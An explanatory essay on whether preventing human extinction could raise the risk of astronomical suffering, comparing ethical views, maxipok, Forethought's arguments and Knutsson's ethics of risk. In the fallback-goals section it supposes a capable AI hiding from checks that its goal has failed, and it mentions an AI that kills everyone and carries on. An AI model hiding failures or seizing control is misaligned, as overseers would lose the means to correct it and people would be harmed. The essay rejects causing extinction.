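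With the competing rates above, stability that halves the extinction rate lowers the chance of lasting suffering if it also cuts the suffering rate by more than 28 per cent. That seems achievable if war and racing between AI developers are major causes of both. Halving both rates, for example, lowers the chance of lasting suffering from 10 to about 7 per cent and raises the chance of a good future from 40 to 57 per cent. But stability can also protect a bad government. If a treaty system halved the extinction rate but made a permanent tyranny easier to maintain, so that the suffering rate rose from 0.02 to 0.03, the chance of lasting suffering would rise to nearly 19 per cent.

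The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is unsupported. Althaus and Gloor offer no evidence for it in their footnote. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that narrow projects against extinction may achieve more with additional money, because they attract less funding, but have smaller and less certain effects on cooperation. DiGiovanni therefore concludes that people who want the benefits of cooperation should promote it directly, and not expect it as a by-product of work on pandemics or asteroids. Among disasters short of extinction, he would prioritize those most likely to damage global cooperation, because power struggles are especially dangerous in a world that still has advanced technology.

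### Shelters

Disaster shelters come closest to the lottery's pure case because their whole purpose is to keep some people alive. Daniel assumed they don't change what the future would be like if humanity survives. But Althaus and Gloor say shelters may lead to worse futures on average if a rebuilt civilization has worse values and fiercer arms races than ours would on its present course.

Gloor goes further and judges that, leaving aside moral uncertainty and cooperation with people who disagree, making recovery more likely would be bad on downside-focused views if it had no other effect. Space colonisation would then be more likely, and the colonists would come from a world that might be worse than ours.

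On the earlier numbers, shelters add little to the probability of astronomical suffering. Suppose they save humanity in 1 per cent of all futures, each of which would otherwise have left no powerful agent. If the rebuilt world has the same 8.9 per cent chance of astronomical suffering as the other outcomes together, shelters add about 0.09 percentage points to the total. If its chance is twice as high, they add about 0.18. These increases would matter more if only a few futures are bad and those are enormous.

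Shelters save humanity only if it would have died out without them. If scattered survivors would have rebuilt anyway, a shelter changes only the speed and quality of the recovery. Gloor makes this point about alternative foods, which people could produce if sunlight or farming failed. Such foods might just speed up rebuilding, and starting again with more people and knowledge could be safer. A reader objected that these foods mainly make collapse less likely, which would spare humanity the nastiness that a collapse could pass on to AI. Daniel's approximation is therefore a reasonable starting point. The claim that shelters make the future worse rests on the same guesses about second civilisations as Gloor's estimate for nuclear war.

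### Fallback goals

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a fallback goal to pursue if its main goal fails its checks. This works in almost the opposite way to a shelter, since it could reduce suffering without saving any human lives. If alignment fails, people may still die, but the remaining AI would have less use for suffering minds.

In the earlier table, an AI holds power in 25 per cent of futures, including those where humans live under it, and each of these futures has a 20 per cent chance of astronomical suffering. If fallback goals halved that chance, the total probability of astronomical suffering would fall from 8.5 to 6 per cent, while the probability of extinction would stay at 20 per cent. This reduction is more than three times as large as the one from moving 5 percentage points of probability from "AI alone" to "humans in charge".

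The halving is only an assumption, and it requires several things to go right. The checks would have to detect the failure, although a capable AI might have reasons to hide it. The fallback would have to survive whatever error damaged the main goal. Developers would also have to install it accurately, which is part of the problem they had failed to solve. A simple goal is easier to specify than human values, but it isn't necessarily safe. An AI with the simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible would still want factories, workers and the resources of other stars. The fallback goal would have to be one that the AI could achieve with few resources and then stop pursuing.

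The low-impact and corrigible designs that Gloor recommends have a similar aim and share these difficulties. Unlike more ambitious alignment, they do not need a complete account of what people value. But a low-impact AI protects people only while nobody builds a more ambitious one, so it would have to stop arms races, as Gloor hopes, without having much impact on anything else.

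## How different ethical views choose between extinction and bad survival

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. In the example of competing rates, halving the rate of extinction raised the chance of a lasting good future from 40 to about 53 per cent and the chance of lasting suffering from 10 to about 13 per cent, a gain of four points for the good future for every point of suffering. Someone who thinks the suffering would be twice as bad as the good future would be good should welcome the change, while someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should regret it. The gain and the loss balance if the suffering would be four times as bad, and better forecasts would not settle whether it would be better or worse than that.

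### Exchange rates between happiness and suffering

An exchange rate is the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of equally intense suffering. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, set it at 1. Someone who sets it at 10 thinks it takes ten years of happiness to make up for one year of misery, and someone who sets it at infinity thinks no amount of happiness is enough.

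The table scores a future in which 99 of every 100 people are happy and one is in misery. Each happy life scores +1, and an empty universe scores 0. Sotala and Gloor score an unhappy life at −1 in their simple sum, but misery could be much worse than that, so the table also shows an unhappy life at −10. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Misery at −1 | Misery at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | 99 − 1 = +98 | 99 − 10 = +89 |
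| Prioritarian, weights doubling | 99 − 2 = +97 | 99 − 2,046 = −1,947 |
| Suffering-focused, exchange rate 1,000 | 99 − 1,000 = −901 | 99 − 10,000 = −9,901 |
| Suffering-focused, nothing outweighs torture (−5 or below) | 99 − 1 = +98 | Worse than empty, however many are happy |

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Here the step from 0 to 1 counts once, the step from −1 to 0 twice, the next step down four times, and so on. On these weights the future is better than an empty universe when the misery is at −5 (99 − 62 = +37) and worse at −6 (99 − 126 = −27). A prioritarian whose weights grew by only a tenth at each step would score the future at about +81 even with misery at −10. Prioritarians can therefore disagree about whether extinction is better than this future, though they would all rather raise the person in misery by one step than one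 of the happy people by one step.

Multiplying the population by 10^25 multiplies every sum in the table without changing any sign. On views that simply add lives up, an astronomical scale makes the disagreement matter more but does not change which outcome is better on each view.

A person can also reject this future without giving suffering any extra weight. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that we should make people happy rather than make happy people. If creating a happy life is neutral, the 99 happy lives count for nothing and the total is −1. They also describe a tradition, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that treats happiness as just the absence of suffering, which leads to the same result. But they cite Greaves's judgement that the idea of neutrality is remarkably difficult to formulate in an acceptable way. The philosophers David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid this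 difficulty, but on their views a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire.

Every row of the table has consequences that most people would find hard to accept. On the classical view, a billion people tortured at −10 are outweighed by a little over ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.001 each. With enough of these barely good lives, the world with the torture would even be better than one where everyone is blissful, a result philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the strictest suffering-focused view, one tortured child makes a galaxy of joyful people worse than a galaxy of bare rock. Sotala and Gloor mention Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child. Some citizens leave when they find out, but they don't necessarily wish the city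 had never existed.

The threshold for torture also looks arbitrary, since suffering just short of it can be outweighed and suffering just past it cannot. An entry summarised in *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners* tries to fix this by making the badness of suffering grow without limit as it approaches the threshold. That removes the sudden jump but doesn't settle where the threshold is.

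### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom proposed *maxipok*, a rule of thumb that avoids exchange rates. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He rejected *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Since nobody can rule out extinction, he argued, under maximin we should do whatever is most beneficial if extinction is coming anyway, and so ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

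Sotala and Gloor reply that maxipok can stand as written, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe plausibly covers futures full of suffering. They object that people discuss the rule as if catastrophe always meant extinction, with a value of zero, when some catastrophes would have negative value. They also say that Bostrom's argument about maximin is wrong because extinction is not the worst case. Once we include the worst cases, following maximin means avoiding futures of terrible suffering, so it might not differ much from maxipok.

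Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, can give bad advice when some catastrophes are worse than extinction. Suppose the chances are 89 per cent for an OK outcome, 10 per cent for extinction with no powerful agent left and 1 per cent for a permanent hellscape, and that a new policy would change them to 90, 5 and 5. Maxipok recommends the policy because an OK outcome becomes one percentage point more likely. But the hellscape becomes four points more likely, so if extinction has zero value, the policy is worthwhile only if the hellscape is less than a quarter as bad as the OK outcome is good. Even a classical utilitarian who thought the hellscape was as bad as the OK outcome is good would reject it. Recognising that some catastrophes are worse than extinction does not solve the problem, because maxipok still treats all catastrophes alike. It also ignores astronomical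 suffering within an OK outcome.

Their defence of maximin has a similar problem. If a hellscape is possible whatever we do, it is the worst case of every action, and maximin ignores its probability. Cutting that probability from 10 per cent to one in a million would then not matter, although making the hellscape smaller or shorter would. Maximin would favour reducing the probability only if some action could bring it to exactly zero. The surest way to do that might be to leave no powerful agent alive, which is very different from what maxipok recommends. Their reply still shows that Bostrom picked the wrong worst case, but his broader objection, that a rule should not consider worst cases without their probabilities, applies to hellscapes as much as to extinction.

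### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

A research group makes a different case against maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which starts from futures that are neither catastrophic nor excellent. MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* (2026) is a companion post. The argument divides the good done by any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the futures that avoid it. If an action changes these to *P′* and *K′*, then

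change in expected value = (*P′* − *P*) × *K* + *P′* × (*K′* − *K*)

Forethought calls the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok is in effect the claim that, in the most important decisions, nearly all of the value of the best actions comes from their existential impact.

The main counterexample to Maxipok is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this cause from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If bioterrorism is the only danger and *K* is 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though its net effect is a loss of four points.

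Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal, and nothing we did could produce one in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three defences of it.

Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best possible course over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures some passing objects and lets others escape. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. Very rich people might run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest of their money on doing good, but they might equally spend it on temples to a favourite god or on collecting stars as a hobby.

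The next defence is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are already close to the best possible outcome, most surviving civilisations might get near the ceiling. Forethought thinks this seems right about good futures but wrong about bad ones, because a hell with ten times as many inhabitants seems about ten times as bad. If the solar system alone can hold a near-perfect utopia, the worst possible hell, spread over the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, is more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gives that hell more than a 1 in 10^22 chance must then conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

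Forethought presents this as a reason to doubt that a ceiling on the value of happiness can justify maxipok, and does not recommend acting on it. Someone with this view might weigh suffering and happiness equally within any one life, or across a small town, and still find that suffering outweighs everything else at cosmic scale, because additional happiness eventually stops counting while additional suffering continues to count.

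The last defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost all other likely uses, so that any future short of the best is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but Forethought's straw polls found that people generally refuse a 50 per cent risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best experiences. Forethought is agnostic about the claim, and adds that even if it is true, groups with different values may divide up space. Some would use their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

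Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything short of catastrophe fade over millions of years. Forethought points out that, if so, the right aim would be the survival of any civilisation that humans started. An AI that killed everyone and carried on would count, so there would be no reason to work on alignment. Forethought also doubts that these effects would all fade, because advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution for as long as it ran, and a group that settled a star system might be able to defend it against much richer attackers. It judges that a permanent arrangement of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. It suggests working on what it calls grand challenges, events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Examples include the rights of digital minds, the ownership of space,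 and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives.

Improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter as much as preventing catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the futures that avoid it are worth on average 10 per cent of the best possible future. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of expected value, while raising the average by one point adds 0.8. This example illustrates only how much room there is for improvement. Raising the average may be harder than raising the chance of survival, and there may be no known way to do it.

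The two-part formula also assumes that our actions can't change how bad catastrophes are. If an action changes their average value from *C* to *C′*, the formula needs another term, (1 − *P′*) × (*C′* − *C*). Suppose *P* is 80 per cent and the average catastrophe is worth −50 because some of them are hells. Fallback goals that raised this average to −25 would add 0.2 × 25 = 5 points without making a catastrophe any less likely or a good future any better. With *K* at 100, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe would add only 1.5 points. Forethought allows that the best action could be to make very bad futures somewhat less bad. Many suffering-focused writers consider the added term the most important.

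### The 2025 debate

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum had already debated the choice between these aims during the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They considered whether the next available worker or donor would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. According to the organisers' post *Announcing*, users could place their avatar on a banner from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and attach a comment.

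Many of the arguments in the *Discussion Thread* concerned tractability. Several people who favoured work against extinction agreed that better futures might matter more, but doubted that anyone could reliably bring them about. One thought extinction was among the few events whose effects would certainly last. Another was uneasy about shaping the future at all, since visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today. Work against extinction also has broader support, because hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct.

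Participants on the other side said that ordinary people already have reason to worry about extinction, but few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future once advanced AI is common. One person objected that almost every political movement thinks it is doing that. Others doubted that the future would be good by default. One wrote that if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock, the expected value of the future could be very bad. A negative utilitarian saw nothing bad in extinction itself.

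The votes are hard to interpret because voters understood the question differently. A footnote defined "our" extinction as that of Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed every human and survived would not count as causing extinction. One voter ignored the footnote for that reason. An organiser then proposed counting such a takeover as extinction if the AI was not conscious or morally valuable, and a participant replied that this built a moral judgement into the question. The voters were also forum users who chose to take part, so even a clear majority would have been weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

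### Risks imposed on people who cannot consent

All the views so far add up good and bad outcomes in some way. Knutsson draws instead on the ethics of risk, which concerns when people may expose others to danger. He thinks imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anybody. Imposing a risk is worse if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed have no say, if somebody else gets the benefit, or if the person deciding gains. An old hermit who swims alone for pleasure, and whose death would affect nobody, is in a much better moral position because he risks only himself.

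Knutsson gives special importance to *pure benefits*, which do not reduce anything bad. Driving a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but it may save her from chronic pain. Driving the same way to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable.

He applies this to projects that would fill space with happy people. The new people's happiness would be a pure benefit, the possible harm is extreme, and future people cannot consent. A future that went badly would also probably contain different people from one that went well, so its victims would have been put at risk for the sake of others who never came to exist. He thinks appealing to something grander than individuals, such as the flourishing of civilisation, does not help, and compares it to accepting the misery of innocent people for national glory.

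On this account, extinction adds no moral concern beyond the deaths themselves. The deaths of ten billion people are ten billion personal disasters, and we should treat them as we treat other involuntary deaths. The absence of later happy people is no more a disaster than a lifeless planet is. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. In the example of competing rates, a project that only halves the extinction rate fails this test because it makes lasting suffering more likely, while work for global stability that halves both rates passes.

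One objection to this argument is that preventing extinction in the near future is not a pure benefit, because it saves billions of living people from death. Knutsson himself counts such deaths as personal disasters, so the better comparison is the drive to the hospital, which he approves of when the added risk is small. Whether the added risk of astronomical suffering is small enough depends on its probability and on how bad the suffering would be. His argument is stronger against people who want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the vast happy population that might follow.

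It is also doubtful that someone who prevents extinction imposes the later risks. A person who deflects an asteroid does not build the torture chambers that someone else might build centuries later, and we do not usually accuse a doctor of endangering the people whom her patient's great-grandchildren will hurt. Knutsson says that by perpetuating the species we "enable" the suffering of later generations, but enabling is a weaker charge than imposing. He also questions whether failing to create someone counts as imposing a risk on others, but does not rely on the answer.

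Another difficulty is that the argument seems to condemn having children, since every child might suffer terribly and no child agrees to be born. Knutsson might accept that, since he calls not creating beings an exceptionally effective way to avoid personal disasters, but most people would not. A defender could answer that a child who runs the risk also gets the chance of a good life, unlike the victims of a bad future. But this answer weakens the argument against the future where 99 per cent are happy, because anyone who could have been born into either group had a 99 per cent chance of happiness too. Knutsson's point about separate victims applies best where the misery falls on a class of minds that never had a chance of anything else, such as workers built to feel pain.

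Finally, he describes a moral hurdle rather than a ban, and does not say how high it is. Almost any large decision exposes someone in the future to some risk. We need to know how much risk is too much before we can compare a measure that saves many lives but slightly raises the risk of suffering with one that does the opposite. That brings back something like an exchange rate.

### Does this reasoning favour extinction?

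If the expected future is worse than an empty universe, it seems to follow that extinction would be good. A participant in the *Discussion Thread* wrote that reducing the risk of extinction just multiplies the negative value of the future. Someone asked why people with this view don't try to increase the risk, and the reply was that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing, whereas arguing against projects that seem harmful doesn't break such rules.

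The most obvious reason not to cause extinction is that it would kill about eight billion people, most of whom want to go on living, and many would die in agony or terror. It would share most of the features that trouble Knutsson about risky projects, since the harm is extreme, the victims have not agreed and others are supposed to benefit. His argument alone does not rule it out, because the aim would be to prevent suffering rather than to provide a pure benefit. But he says that people should treat an extinction by mass death as they would treat any involuntary mass death, and nobody thinks it acceptable to cause those.

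Such an attempt would probably also fail to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, since most disasters would leave survivors in a poorer and more violent world, perhaps with advanced technology still in it. Suppose an attempt had a 5 per cent chance of ending all such risk and a 95 per cent chance of leaving a damaged world. It would raise the total risk if the damaged world's risk were even 6 per cent higher than ours, since 0.95 × 1.06 is slightly more than 1. An attempt that used AI, or left AI behind, might put an agent with no concern for suffering in control of the future.

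People who give strong priority to suffering also have reason to cooperate with those who hold other values, because they are a minority and need others to build safeguards into AI and to write laws. They would lose far more by making enemies of everyone else than they could gain by acting alone. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that people with different values would disagree if they had to choose between extinction and astronomical suffering. To avoid conflict, they recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, or that reduce both, because these are in everyone's interest. DiGiovanni also warns that violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering.

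A suffering-focused person might also be wrong about ethics. Extinction cannot be undone, and if happiness can outweigh misery, extinction could destroy almost everything worth having. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare the stakes of different moral theories, so it is unclear how much weight to give this possibility. Forethought lists several methods, such as assuming that all theories agree on the size of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, and they can give different answers. But justifying an irreversible act that most moral views regard as monstrous would take far more certainty than anyone has.

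None of these practical reasons would apply to a button that painlessly ended all life in the universe, with no chance of failure and nobody left to object. Critics of negative utilitarianism have long used cases like this. A strict minimiser of suffering would have to press the button, unless she was unsure of her view or also believed in rights. Classical utilitarians face a similar case, in which a button painlessly kills everyone and replaces them with happier beings. Both cases count against views that consider only totals, although nobody faces either choice in practice.

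### Aims that both sides share

In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Teo Ajantaival also compares survival to a lottery. People can disagree about whether to buy more tickets and still agree that improving the ones they have would be good. He argues that virtually every moral view favours reducing suffering risks if nothing else changes. Sotala and Gloor add that views about rights, autonomy or flourishing give separate reasons to reduce these risks, since minds in agony have little of any of these.

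Several causes of suffering also endanger survival or hurt people now. Ajantaival lists fanaticism, escalating conflict, sadistic or vengeful people in power, incentives to ignore harm, and a lack of concern for some kinds of beings. Knutsson suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering today and might make such wars less rewarding, which could prevent a worse conflict later. Forethought's recommendations overlap with these. It proposes spreading power among several countries and companies when advanced AI arrives, and postponing irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

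Ajantaival credits Magnus Vinding with a strategy called the bounding approach. The causes of the worst outcomes, such as cruelty among rulers and hostility between states, make one another worse, so the risk rises steeply when several of them are severe at once. Nobody knows exactly how much risk each combination of causes creates, but people can still keep the risk low by holding every known cause at a moderate level, instead of trying to eliminate one and neglecting the rest.

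The strategy suits people who disagree about exchange rates between happiness and suffering, because hardly anyone wants to risk the worst outcomes. It requires knowing which actions make those outcomes less likely. Ajantaival concedes that long-term effects can be so uncertain that we cannot tell whether an action helps. But he thinks people can often find robust strategies without predicting outcomes, as they do in games and business.

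It is harder to apply when moving away from one peak means moving towards another. The strong world government in Forethought's example would prevent terrorists from killing everyone and would probably make war between great powers less likely. It would also concentrate power in a single institution, which is what a sadist or fanatic would most like to control.
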